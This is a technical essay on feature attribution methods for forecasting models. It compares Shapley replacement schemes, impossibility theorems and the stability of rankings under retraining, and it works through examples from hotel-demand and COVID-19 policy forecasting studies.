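In the first, they trained a model on a lender's records to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one by one, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is nearly guaranteed, since a linear model's marginal Shapley values measure exactly how much the prediction changes when an input is set to its average. The test still shows why an applicant who wants a different decision from this particular model needs marginal values, since changing an input that the model doesn't use won't help.

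In the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because they also gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped.

Chen and colleagues found that another linear model, which itself spreads weight over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Changing the forecaster may therefore be a better way to learn which covariates are informative than changing the explanation.

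Not everyone accepts this division. Sarpong and Commey contrast Janzing and colleagues with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who recommend conditional replacement for risk management because marginal replacement can give correlated inputs implausibly large shares. For example, the hotel formula with coefficients −40 and +0.55 also fits all the training data, and its marginal shares are −20 for closures and +11 for mobility.

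*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) claims that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It proposes splitting each value into a direct part and a part that comes from dependence on other inputs. In the closures-only formula, mobility's −4.5 would come entirely from dependence. Reporting the split is better than reporting only the total because it would prevent a manager from concluding that the formula contains mobility.

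### The July 2026 critique

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) takes the argument to forecasting, where neighbouring values of a series are nearly always correlated. It sets two conditions for a faithful attribution:

- Models that agree on all realistic inputs must receive the same attributions.
- An input must receive zero if it adds no information about the forecast once all the other inputs are known.

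It then tests methods on three models that forecast the next value of a series from an earlier value x₁ and the latest value x₂:

f₁ = βx₂
f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁
f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

For f₁ and f₂, the data follow x₂ = δx₁ + noise. For f₃ there is no noise, so the bracket is always zero and f₃ gives the same forecasts as f₁. By the two conditions, x₁ should get zero credit under f₁ and f₃ and some credit under f₂. The table shows the credit x₁ received.

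| Method | f₁ (should be zero) | f₂ (should be above zero) | f₃ (should be zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Three other gradient methods fail in the same way as integrated gradients. Only Dynamask gets all three models right, and only if an attribution of 0.01 counts as credit. The paper counts it, and consistently marks TS-MULE's 0.01 under f₁ as an error. If we treat 0.01 as noise, no method gets all three right. FIT and WinIT avoid false credit but also miss the real dependence in f₂, perhaps because they were designed for classifiers.

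Despite the paper's title, marginal replacement does fairly well in its results. KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, which both use it, are right about f₁ and f₂. According to a proof sketch in the paper, both marginal and conditional Shapley values credit x₁ under f₁, but only the conditional ones do, as the 0.00 for KernelSHAP confirms.

The verdict on f₃ depends on accepting the first condition, and there is a good objection to that condition. The formula f₃ does contain x₁, and how it behaves when x₁ and x₂ no longer move together is a property of the model, even if the past data never showed it. This matters for unusual policies. If a government closed hotels' restaurants but left travel alone, the three hotel formulas would differ by up to 18 rooms. Conditional shares are identical for all three, so a planner could not use them to foresee this. Marginal shares show that the formulas differ, but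 not which one is right.

The second condition has its own problem when one covariate determines another. Once we know either mobility or closures, the other adds nothing to the hotel forecast. The condition therefore requires a share of zero for both, even though together they lower the forecast by 9 rooms. The paper treats building a method that satisfies both conditions as an open problem.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

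*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that holds even with a single input, so correlation between inputs is not the only obstacle. The limit applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives shares that add up to the gap between the forecast and the average reference forecast. When a model is a sum of one-input functions, a linear method, in the paper's sense, gives each input a share that depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties.

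Suppose a user wants to tell from an input's share whether a slight increase in that input raises or lowers the forecast. The theorem implies that, in the worst case, any rule that uses only the shares does no better than a coin flip. Such a rule reports a rise at least as often when the forecast would fall as when it would rise.

The proof keeps a model fixed near today's input and changes it elsewhere until the share takes any desired value. We can build a similar example with the hotel. Suppose last week's demand is held at 90, and half the training weeks had no cut in mobility while the other half had a 40% cut. The mobility-only formula is then 95 − 0.45 × mobility cut. A second model falls by 0.9 rooms per percentage point up to a cut of 30%, then rises by 0.9 per point. Both forecast 95 rooms with no cut and 77 with a 40% cut, so mobility's share at a 40% cut is −9 in both. But if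 the cut deepens from 40% to 45%, the forecast falls by 2.25 rooms in the first model and rises by 4.5 in the second.

The theorem applies only to inputs that are continuous or have more than a few possible values, and only when the reference values lie outside the range the user is asking about. The class of models must also be flexible enough to bend in this way, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a yes/no promotion flag. In an additive forecaster, the flag's share on a promotion day always has the same sign as the effect of switching it on.

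Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since real networks might not bend in ways that mislead attributions. They trained ten networks on each of five data tables and three image collections, then used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a reference of zero, the average of the rescaled data, than with each input's minimum as the reference. Simple gradients and similar local methods sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images. None of the datasets were time series.

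All the methods still describe linear models correctly, so the shares in the first hotel formula are correct. The gradient correctly describes how the forecast responds to sufficiently small changes in the inputs. The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

The most useful option is to run the model repeatedly. If the output can change by at most L per unit of an input, n runs at random points within a distance δ detect a change of size ε with probability

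1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Suppose the hotel forecast can change by at most 1 room per percentage point of mobility, and the manager wants to detect a change of 1 room within 10 points. Then 2ε/(Lδ) = 0.2, and a test with 20 runs succeeds about 99% of the time. Varying many inputs together takes far more runs, about 20,000 in an example with ten inputs from Bilodeau and colleagues. At the 66 milliseconds that Hertel and colleagues measured for one Chronos-2 forecast, 20,000 runs would take about 22 minutes.

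### Choosing a replacement for a stated purpose

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task concretely before choosing a method. In forecasting, the task usually determines what replaces a removed covariate, and each replacement can be checked directly.

| Purpose | Replacement | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why the forecast changed since last week | Last week's inputs | Run the model on both weeks' inputs |
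| Find out how the deployed model responds to closures | Marginal, or a chosen policy such as no closures | Change the index and run the model again |
| Find out whether a model relies on a forbidden input through others | Conditional | Test how well the other inputs predict the forbidden one |
| Decide which data are worth collecting | Conditional, or withholding | Refit without the covariate and compare the errors |

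Frye and colleagues ran a version of the last check. They predicted whether people had used LSD from ten yes/no answers about other drugs, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those answers. The average gain in accuracy from adding each answer agreed with the full model's conditional values, not its marginal ones.

Researchers could settle a dispute over which replacement to use in the same way. They would write down the manager's questions, answer them by running or refitting the model directly for a sample of past weeks, and count how often the attributions from each replacement lead to the right answer. If there are few questions, the manager can skip the attribution and use the direct answers.

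When covariates move together, Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent factors, for which the two kinds of replacement agree. In the hotel data, closures and mobility form one such factor, and its share is −9 rooms under all three formulas and both replacements. Bookings could confirm a split of those 9 rooms between closures and mobility only if the data included weeks when hotels closed but people still travelled, or the reverse.

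## Do importance rankings survive retraining and new data?

Past bookings don't determine how to split the credit between closures and mobility, so next month's refit could rank the two in the opposite order. A manager who sees closures drop from first to third will want to know whether demand has changed or only the calculation. Four things can change a covariate's rank, and more computing helps with only some of them.

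| What changes | Example | Does more computing help? |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random samples | KernelSHAP draws different coalitions | Yes: more samples reduce the noise, and an exact calculation removes it |
| The random seed of training | The network starts from different weights | Partly: an average over many trainings settles down, but each network keeps its own ranking |
| The choice among equally accurate models | Another architecture forecasts just as well | No: more training only finds more candidates |
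| The period or series explained | The data now include a winter | No: the change may be real |

### Measuring the change

Suppose the chain trains the same network twice and gets these average shares, in rooms and without their signs:

| Covariate | First training | Rank | Second training | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure index | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cut in mobility | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Holidays | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
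| Room price | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

If d is a covariate's difference in rank and n is the number of covariates, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here the squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The value is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A simpler measure is the overlap of the top covariates. Only mobility is in the top two in both trainings, so the overlap is 50%.

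To see how far the shares themselves moved, which neither measure shows, the analyst needs the spread of one covariate's share over several trainings. If five trainings gave closures a share of 7, 3, 6, 8 and 1 rooms, the mean would be 5 rooms and the standard deviation 2.9 rooms.

### Noise from the explainer

*The best way to select features?* (Man and Chan, 2020) trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) and reran three explainers with different random seeds. Its instability index takes the variance of each covariate's rank across runs, averages it over the top k covariates and takes the square root. Raising the number of repetitions from 1 to 1,000 lowered the index, but it reached zero on only one of four datasets.

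They conclude that the selected inputs don't converge to a unique set. Near-ties in the importance scores are a likely reason. In their synthetic data, 20 of the 40 inputs were pure noise. A forest that barely uses two inputs gives them almost equal scores, so their order can keep changing long after the scores have settled.

The choice of reference cases adds noise too. *GroupSegment-SHAP* explained one test case per dataset ten times, each time with different reference cases. KernelSHAP's attributions varied the most, while those from *GroupSegment-SHAP*, which treats groups of inputs as players, stayed similar. Kechyn's five seeds also varied only the reference cases, not the trained network. Zhao and colleagues found little variation between random draws in eight of nine cases.

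When there are few players, the analyst can avoid sampling noise by evaluating every coalition, as Hertel and colleagues did with all 128 coalitions in their study. The importance ranking for a given model is then the same every time, as long as the reference values are fixed.

### Retraining from another seed

Users of the Temporal Fusion Transformer need to know whether its covariate rankings change with the training seed, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. The percentiles that Lim and colleagues report, and the distributions of weights in *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation*, cover only variation between test cases, so a narrow range doesn't mean that retraining would produce the same weights.

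When forecasting papers repeat training, they usually do it to check how much the error varies. *TStruct* (2026), for example, trained a forecaster with five seeds, and its squared error on hourly transformer data at the shortest horizon was always 0.344 or 0.345. But the three hotel formulas had identical errors and different rankings, so a stable error doesn't show that the ranking is stable.

The closest experiment used tabular data, not time series. In *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) generated a classification task with ten inputs, of which three mattered. One determined the label in 45% of cases, another in 35% and the third in 20%. They trained several kinds of network ten times each. TabNet, which computes a mask over its inputs much as the Temporal Fusion Transformer computes selection weights, ranked the three inputs in the right order in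 only four of ten runs. In three runs, a useless input ranked in the top three. TabNet's accuracy was above 99.6% in every run.

Part of this instability comes from the correlation between the two strongest inputs, which is about 0.64 because of how the researchers built the data. These two often swapped ranks, but correlation doesn't explain why useless inputs ranked in the top three.

### Why correlated covariates rule out a perfect ranking

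Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this instability is unavoidable, because a ranking cannot always be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete at the same time. A complete ranking puts one covariate of every pair ahead of the other.

The hotel example illustrates the proof. One refit uses only closures, and another, equally accurate, uses only mobility. A complete ranking must rank one input above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both refits. Ranking closures first is unfaithful to the refit that uses only mobility, and the reverse order is unfaithful to the other refit. A faithful ranking must therefore change with each refit or report a tie.

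If two covariates are interchangeable, two training runs will rank them in opposite orders half the time. Caraker and colleagues report that this happened 48% of the time on a breast cancer dataset, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Their estimates of how much importance differs between correlated covariates are less reliable than the theorem. For boosted trees (small trees added one after another), their formula gives the ratio of the favoured covariate's importance to its correlated partner's as 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between the two. At ρ = 0.9 this is 5.3, but they measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. This error doesn't affect the impossibility result, which requires only two good models that rank the covariates differently.

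### Equally accurate forecasters

Forecasting models with similar accuracy often disagree. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained 19 neural architectures on 11 datasets with ten seeds and several settings, and kept every model whose validation error was within 5% of the best. For one day of Spanish electricity prices, all 208 remaining models forecast the same daily shape, but 98 forecast a higher price after 24 hours and 110 a lower one. Averaged over all the datasets, about 20% of the models forecast a move in the opposite direction from the majority at any given step.

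Albini and colleagues' result has implications for attributions, which they leave to future work. If two models give the same reference forecast but different forecasts for today, at least one additive share must differ. Shares can also differ when the forecasts match, as they do for the hotel formulas. Disagreement between forecasts therefore probably understates disagreement between attributions. Albini and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Berry, Cevik and Ozyegen of how reliance on inputs varies among forecasting models.

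### Policy rankings over longer training periods

The best public record of how covariate ranks change with new data comes from two studies of COVID-19 in the United States. In *A hypothesis-free bridging of disease dynamics and non-pharmaceutical policies* (2022), Wang, Wang and colleagues forecast daily cases for the next 35 days from indices of 13 policies. They extended the method to the vaccination period in *From policy to prediction* (2022), adding vaccination delivery as a fourteenth policy. The training periods all began on 4 April 2020 and differed only in their end dates.

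The forecaster uses boosted trees, not a neural network, to predict the transmission rate from the policies, and equations for the spread of disease turn that rate into cases. A policy's "relative influence" is the improvement in fit from the splits on that policy, averaged over the trees and expressed as a percentage. The table shows how six policies rank for each number of training days.

| Policy | 126 | 147 | 154 | 175 | 252 | 259 | 308 | 329 |
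|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on gatherings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| School closing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Protection of elderly people | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Facial coverings | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Workplace closing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Restrictions on gatherings ranked first every time, with 28% to 42% of the influence, but the middle of the ranking changed a great deal. Facial coverings rose from eleventh to third as the period grew from 259 to 308 days. Workplace closing rose from eighth to second when the period grew by only three weeks, as its influence increased from 5.4% to 16.0%.

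The rank correlation between those last two rankings is still 0.86, because most of the 14 policies moved little. A single summary number can therefore hide the one change a policymaker would care about. Some of the movement is also less significant than it looks, because the policies in third to eighth place at 259 days were all between 6.1% and 6.9%, so tiny changes could reorder them.

At least one change reflects the data. Vaccination delivery had no influence in the two periods that ended before vaccination began, but its influence was 2.5% at 308 days and 4.6% at 329 days. For the other policies, we can't separate the effect of new data from that of the random seed, because fitting involves random sampling and the studies report no repeat fits.

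The table probably understates the instability, because the periods overlap heavily and the rankings come only from the eight of 33 periods where the forecast error was below 10%. The error in the other periods reached 128%.

The ranks also depend on which other covariates the model has. In a model with only mobility data and 238 training days, visits to parks ranked first and workplaces second. When Wang and colleagues added four policy covariates and kept the same 238 days, workplaces ranked above parks, and both ranked below testing, facial coverings and contact tracing.

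A change in the ranking can also be a useful warning. *Explainable Adaptive Tree-based Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) treats a shift in which past values matter as a reason to retrain the model or switch to another.

### Remedies and their price

**Averaging over seeds.** Caraker and colleagues train M models, average each covariate's importance and rank the averages. To order two covariates reliably, they recommend

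M = 2.71 × (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the average difference between the two importances and σ is the standard deviation of that difference over retrainings. If closures and holidays differ by 2 rooms on average, with a standard deviation of 4, the chain needs 11 trainings. If they differ by half a room, it needs 174. With that many, and normally distributed differences, the averages come out in the wrong order about 5% of the time. Truly interchangeable covariates have Δ = 0, so no number of trainings can order them and the honest result is a tie.

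The average describes a training procedure rather than the network in use. The chain can avoid this mismatch by also averaging the forecasts of the M networks. Shapley values with fixed reference values are linear in the model, so the average of the networks' signed shares exactly equals the share in the averaged forecast. This requires running M networks for every forecast.

Uçar and Hajiramezanali average the networks' parameters instead, so only one network has to be stored. This gave the right top three in all ten of their runs, but it worked less well for deeper networks, and a Temporal Fusion Transformer is deep.

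**Grouping correlated covariates.** In the example with two trainings, the first attributes 13 rooms to closures and mobility together, and the second attributes 12. If the pair is treated as one entry, both trainings rank it first, holidays second and price third, so the rank correlation rises from 0.4 to 1. However, the manager can no longer say anything about closures alone. *OmniTFT* adds up weights within groups and also trains the network to concentrate its weight on few groups, so a clear ranking is partly a product of the training objective.

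*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a covariate among all models that are nearly as accurate as a reference model. If we allow only hotel formulas where closures and mobility never raise demand, each covariate's share lies between 0 and −9 rooms, and the two always add up to −9. Without that restriction, the range has no limits, because the coefficients can grow indefinitely in opposite directions. The range therefore depends on which models the analyst allows. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that such ranges can shift when the data change slightly. According to Ewald and colleagues, it instead reports a distribution of importance with confidence intervals.

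In **stability selection**, the analyst reruns a selection method on many random subsets of the data and keeps the covariates selected in, say, at least 80% of the runs. This removes covariates that were selected by chance. It can also remove both members of a correlated pair. If each run selects either closures or mobility, each appears in about half the runs and neither reaches 80%. With time series, the subsets should be unbroken stretches of time, and a neural forecaster must be retrained on each one.

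### Stable and wrong, unstable and faithful

A stable ranking can still be wrong or uninformative. In the experiment by Uçar and Hajiramezanali, a selector called L2X ranked the top three inputs in the same order in eight of ten runs, but that order was wrong because it put the strongest input last of the three. In the COVID-19 studies, international travel controls had zero influence in all eight rankings. The index probably hardly varied, as with the policy indices in Cyprus, so these zeros don't show whether the controls had an effect.

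The closures-only and mobility-only refits each have a correct ranking, so instability doesn't prove that an explanation is bad either. Averaging the two refits' shares gives closures and mobility −4.5 rooms each, a stable result that describes neither refit. Researchers also use "stability" for other properties, such as how strongly a network's internal representation reacts to small changes in its input. Li and colleagues measured this and found the highest faithfulness score on the dataset with the least stable representation.

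A manager who wants to know why the deployed network forecast 72 rooms should use that network's ranking, even if a refit would change it. But a ranking from a single training run is weak evidence about which data to keep buying. For that decision, the manager should rely only on orderings that most good models share.

### Measuring stability in practice

A useful study would train the Temporal Fusion Transformer, PatchDecomp and one black-box forecaster on data with static, past-only and known-future covariates. Training each model with ten seeds on each of four non-overlapping periods would take 120 runs. The researchers would then explain the same test forecasts from every trained network, using both the network's own weights or terms and exact Shapley values for whole covariates.

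Tests of ranking stability should change one thing at a time. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) does this for a hospital mortality model by fixing a learned list of patterns in the patients' data and retraining only the part that chooses among them. The importance rankings from five seeds have a rank correlation of 0.87. A similar test for forecasting would report the rank correlation, the overlap of the top three covariates and the spread of each covariate's share of importance, separately for seeds, architectures and periods. It should also include a shuffled covariate, which ought to rank last, and a near-copy of a useful covariate, which ought to swap ranks with the original.

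The most important question is whether rankings differ as much between seeds as between periods. If they do, a move like workplace closing's from eighth to second could be the result of randomness in training. If they differ much less between seeds, such a move reflects the data, and the analyst can ask what changed in those three weeks.

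## Policy indicators in pandemic forecasters

When Wang and colleagues gave their forecaster three more weeks of data, workplace closing rose from eighth to second in importance among its policy covariates. To judge whether this means that closing workplaces had started to work, we need to know how the analyst turned policy into numbers, how governments used the policy, and what the importance score measures.

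### Turning policy into a number

The simplest policy covariate is a closure flag. Farhangi and colleagues, whose forecaster DemandNet predicts hotel demand, score each US state's closure policy from 0 (open) to 1 (all counties closed).

A richer source is the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database in which researchers scored governments' measures for each day of the pandemic. For school closing, 0 means no measures, 1 a recommendation to close, 2 a requirement for some types of school to close, and 3 a requirement for all to close. The scores are ordered but not evenly spaced, so moving from 1 to 2 may change people's behaviour much more than moving from 2 to 3.

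The tracker also combines nine scores into a stringency index from 0 to 100. Eight describe closures and limits on movement or gatherings, and the ninth describes public information campaigns. The index does not include mask rules.

sub-index = 100 × (score − ½ if the measure covers only part of the country) / highest possible score
stringency index = average of the nine sub-indices

Closing all schools nationwide gives a sub-index of 100, and closing them in one region gives 100 × 2.5/3 = 83. Raising any one measure from zero to its maximum adds 11 points to the stringency index. An index of 22 could mean that schools and workplaces are fully closed, or that borders are closed and the government is running an information campaign. A forecaster that takes only the index receives the same input in both cases, so no attribution method can identify which measure mattered.

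The alternative is to supply the scores separately, as Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) do in *EpiWorld* for 13 of the tracker's policies. This preserves the distinctions between policies but gives the forecaster covariates that tend to move together.

### Why policy data are hard to learn from

Single policy indices scored low in the Cyprus study by Komodromos and colleagues because forecasters learn little from policies that stay the same for months. None of the tracker's indices for Cyprus changed after May 2022, although the data ran to the end of that year. The researchers note that the government may have kept its measures stable or that the tracker may have stopped collecting data. An unchanged index can therefore reflect missing data rather than a constant policy.

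Governments also adopt several measures at once. If every region in the data closes its schools and bans gatherings on the same day, the two measures cannot be separated, as with closures and mobility in the hotel example. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a review of evidence from four countries, notes that governments combined measures in many ways and that strictness and compliance varied.

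The same review notes that policymakers introduce measures in response to case data, a problem it calls endogeneity. Because a strict policy is therefore a sign that infections are rising, a forecaster could learn to predict more cases when the index goes up. An attribution that credited the index with raising the forecast would be faithful to that forecaster, but it would not mean that restrictions spread the disease.

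### A closure effect read from a curve

DemandNet forecasts hotel demand in eight US cities, using daily data from 2013 to 2020. Its other inputs include COVID-19 cases and Google's measures of mobility. After the correlation filter for static features, a recurrent autoencoder compresses the time-varying inputs into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct them. Because these numbers mix the covariates and are learned for reconstruction, not for their connection with demand, they can't be used to determine what any one covariate contributes.

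Farhangi and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of closures with a second, simpler network. They vary one input across its range, hold the others at their means, and plot the output. For Florida, they plot hotel revenue against the closure policy and against the logarithm of daily new cases. They conclude that closures hurt hotel demand and revenue more than mobility or new cases did.

The curve shows how this network responds, but it doesn't establish how much closures matter. Reading the three hotel formulas the same way would give closure effects of 10, 18 and 0 rooms, even though the formulas fit the bookings equally well.

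Training on data from 2013 onwards adds to the problem. The closure flag is 0 every day until early 2020, and the first closures came within weeks of the first infections and the collapse in travel. The flag therefore partly marks the start of the pandemic, and it could show a large effect even if travellers had stayed home of their own accord.

DemandNet also takes the closure policy for the whole horizon as a known-future covariate. At 80 days, the better of its two versions had an average error of 0.020, compared with 0.037 for the best competitor. Farhangi and colleagues credit its lead at long horizons to the policy input, but neither of their two experiments tests the model without it. A test on past data can also supply the closures that actually happened, whereas a hotel manager in March 2020 did not know which closures would be in force 80 days later.

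### Behaviour in place of policy

*DeepCOVIDNet* (Ramchandani, Fan and Mostafavi, 2020) forecasts infections in US counties without any policy indicator. Its inputs are census data, past cases and measures of what people did, such as how long they stayed at home and how many visitors came from other counties. The network predicts which of four ranges the rise in cases will fall into seven days ahead. On data from June 2020, it was right 63.7% of the time, compared with at most 33% for always guessing the same range.

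They ranked the inputs by replacing one at a time with random values and measuring how much accuracy the network lost. The past rise in cases came first, followed by total infections in all counties and the number of visitors from other counties. Time spent at home also ranked among the important inputs. They measured this on part of the training data, so the ranking may include patterns that the network memorized and that would not help with new data.

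They also looked for interactions between groups of inputs. The network multiplies the vectors for each pair of groups, and they took the average size of the products as the strength of the interaction. Census data interacted notably with almost every other group, although few single census features ranked as important. The low rankings may arise because the census features, drawn from a set of 2,100, overlap so much that losing any one of them hardly affects the forecasts. Later layers can shrink or cancel a product, just as they can a selection weight, so its size may not reflect its effect on the forecast.

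Ramchandani and colleagues suggest that policymakers could design control strategies around the important factors. But a stay-at-home order can affect this forecast only by changing behaviour, and the inputs don't distinguish people who stayed home because of an order from those who did so for fear of infection. The high rank of time at home is evidence that behaviour helps predict infections, but it doesn't show how much an order would change behaviour.

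If an analyst added a stay-at-home flag to this network, the flag might get almost no importance even if the order worked well, because the mobility data would already reflect the change that the order caused. Low importance for a policy indicator can therefore mean that the policy affects the outcome through another input.

### Does a policy index improve the forecast?

Komodromos and colleagues tested whether the stringency index helps predict infections, which is a narrower question than whether policy works. They forecast daily infections in Cyprus seven days ahead with XGBoost, then refitted the model without the index. The table shows average percentage errors for single days and for the week's total.

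| Test period | Error measured on | With the index | Without the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Single days | 24.9% | 29.0% |
| First | Week's total | 20.7% | 27.2% |
| Second | Single days | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Second | Week's total | 14.5% | 15.9% |

The index clearly helped in the first period, which included half of the largest wave. In the second, the difference for single days was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The comparison omits a third period because the index was constant throughout it.

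This result fits with the low importance of the individual policy scores, which is why only the overall index was kept. A change in any of the nine measures moves the index, so it varies more often than any one of them and gives the trees more variation to split on. The drop in error doesn't explain why the index helps. Strict rules may have held infections down, or governments may have tightened the rules because they expected a wave.

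Their second forecaster, ARIMAX, is a classical statistical model and needs inputs without trends or weekly cycles. They therefore transform each covariate y that has such patterns:

(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) − (yₜ₋₇ − yₜ₋₈)

If they treat the stringency index this way and the government raises it by 20 points and leaves it there, the transformed index is +20 on the day of the change, −20 seven days later and 0 on all other days. The model could then use when the rules changed but not how strict they were. Adding the index, weather and hospital data lowered the error for single days from 18.9% to 17.7% in the first period but raised it from 19.6% to 21.9% in the third. Since they added these inputs all at once, we can't tell what the index contributed.

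Memon and colleagues provide a broader comparison, using weekly data for US states from December 2020 to February 2022. They ran several epidemic forecasters with and without policy inputs, forecasting 12 weeks ahead. On data unlike the training data, policy inputs lowered the average error of EARTH, a neural forecaster, by 17%, from 0.271 to 0.224. They lowered the error of MechBayes, which models the spread of disease explicitly, by 37%, from 0.930 to 0.590. MechBayes probably gained more because it is more rigid and had fewer other ways to anticipate a change. The accuracy a policy indicator adds therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the indicator.

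### Shifting one input in 3,142 counties

Islam, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting County Level COVID-19 Infection and Feature Sensitivity*, trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer on daily cases in 3,142 US counties. The model uses 13 days of data to forecast the next 15. Its covariates include the share of older residents, the percentage of people fully vaccinated and the change in distance travelled, taken from phone data. None of these is an index of government policy, though vaccination comes closest.

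They measured each input's influence with a version of the Morris index. They add a small amount Δ to one input in every county on every day, run the trained network again and average the change:

Morris index of input i = Σ over counties c and days t of |forecast with xᵢ + Δ − original forecast| / (C × T × Δ)
scaled index = Morris index × standard deviation of input i

C is the number of counties and T is the number of days, here 640. Dividing by Δ turns the change into a slope, and the scaling accounts for some inputs varying more than others.

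In the first hotel formula, the closure index has a weight of −10 and the mobility cut a weight of −0.2. Adding 0.1 to the closure index lowers every forecast by 1 room, so its Morris index is 1/0.1 = 10. If half the weeks had full closure and a 40% cut in mobility and the other half had neither, the standard deviations are 0.5 for the closure index and 20 for the mobility cut. The scaled index is then 10 × 0.5 = 5 for closures and 0.2 × 20 = 4 for mobility.

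The index ignores the direction of the effect, so closures would still score 5 if their weight were +10. It also ignores interactions, because only one input moves at a time, and the effects of large changes, because Δ is small. Closures would score close to zero in a network that responds only when the closure index passes 0.7, if most weeks were far from that threshold. Shifting closures everywhere while holding mobility fixed also creates combinations of the two that never occurred.

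Vaccination and recent disease spread had by far the highest scaled indices. Islam and colleagues call this proof of the impact of vaccination on COVID-19. But the indices have no sign, so they can't show whether higher vaccination coverage raises or lowers the network's case forecast. Coverage also rose steadily from December 2020, so the network may have used it partly as a proxy for the date.

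The ranking also depends on which standard deviations were used. The paper lists a standard deviation of 22.9 for vaccination, in percentage points, and 0.19 for disease spread, which is a fraction. The network receives inputs rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the slopes refer to the rescaled inputs and the standard deviations to the original ones, the difference in units favors vaccination by a factor of about 100. The paper doesn't specify whether its standard deviations are for the original or the rescaled inputs.

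Islam and colleagues also trained separate networks, each with the share of one age group as the static covariate and vaccination as the time-varying one. Because the vaccination index was similar in all the networks, the researchers conclude that raising vaccination rates would be equally effective in several age groups. But the vaccination input covers a county's whole population. The networks had no data on who was vaccinated, so they can't support a comparison between vaccinating people in their forties and vaccinating teenagers.

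### Comparing sensitivity with observed infections

Two later studies from the same group compare the scores with data the forecaster did not use. In *Population Age Group Sensitivity for COVID-19 Infections with Deep Learning*, Islam, Davis and colleagues (2023) trained eight Temporal Fusion Transformers, each with the population share of a different age group. They raised or lowered each share by up to one percentage point, ranked the groups by how strongly the forecasts responded, and compared this ranking with recorded infection rates.

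People aged 18–29 came first in both rankings, with 18.9% infected, and children under five came last in both, with 6.4%. According to the paper's table, the rank correlation is about 0.9. The result for ages 5–17 is unclear because the two ranks are one place apart in the table but five places apart in the text.

Agreement between the rankings is weaker support than it seems. The sensitivity score measures how a county's forecast would change if more of its residents were in their twenties, while the infection rate measures how many people in their twenties caught the virus. Counties with many young adults often have universities or large cities, which could raise the forecast for other reasons. The algorithm as printed also sums signed changes, so a group whose share raises the forecast in half the counties and lowers it equally in the other half would score zero.

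Islam, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Time Series Transformer Models and Sensitivity Analysis of Population Age Groups*, used a single transformer forecaster, FEDformer, with all eight age shares as inputs. Of the eight attribution methods they compared, the Morris method did best on three of four deletion-test measures. As with the electricity data, these tests pool all inputs, and past cases alone received 42% of the importance.

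The eight age shares each received an importance between 4.6% and 5.3%. In the two test weeks of December 2021, the age groups' actual shares of cases ranged from 3.0% to 24.6%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the importances miss the actual shares by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.5 points if every group is given an equal 12.5%. The published importances alone therefore contain almost no information about which age groups were infected. The paper reports smaller gaps of 3.4 to 3.9 points for its weekly comparison, which probably rescales the scores differently.

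Vaccination shows how much these results depend on the forecaster and the measure.

| Forecaster | Measure | Result for vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, US counties | Scaled Morris index | Among the top two |
| Same network | Selection weight | 7.9%, fifth of nine past inputs |
| FEDformer, US counties | Share of importance, Morris method | 4.4%, lowest of 13 inputs |
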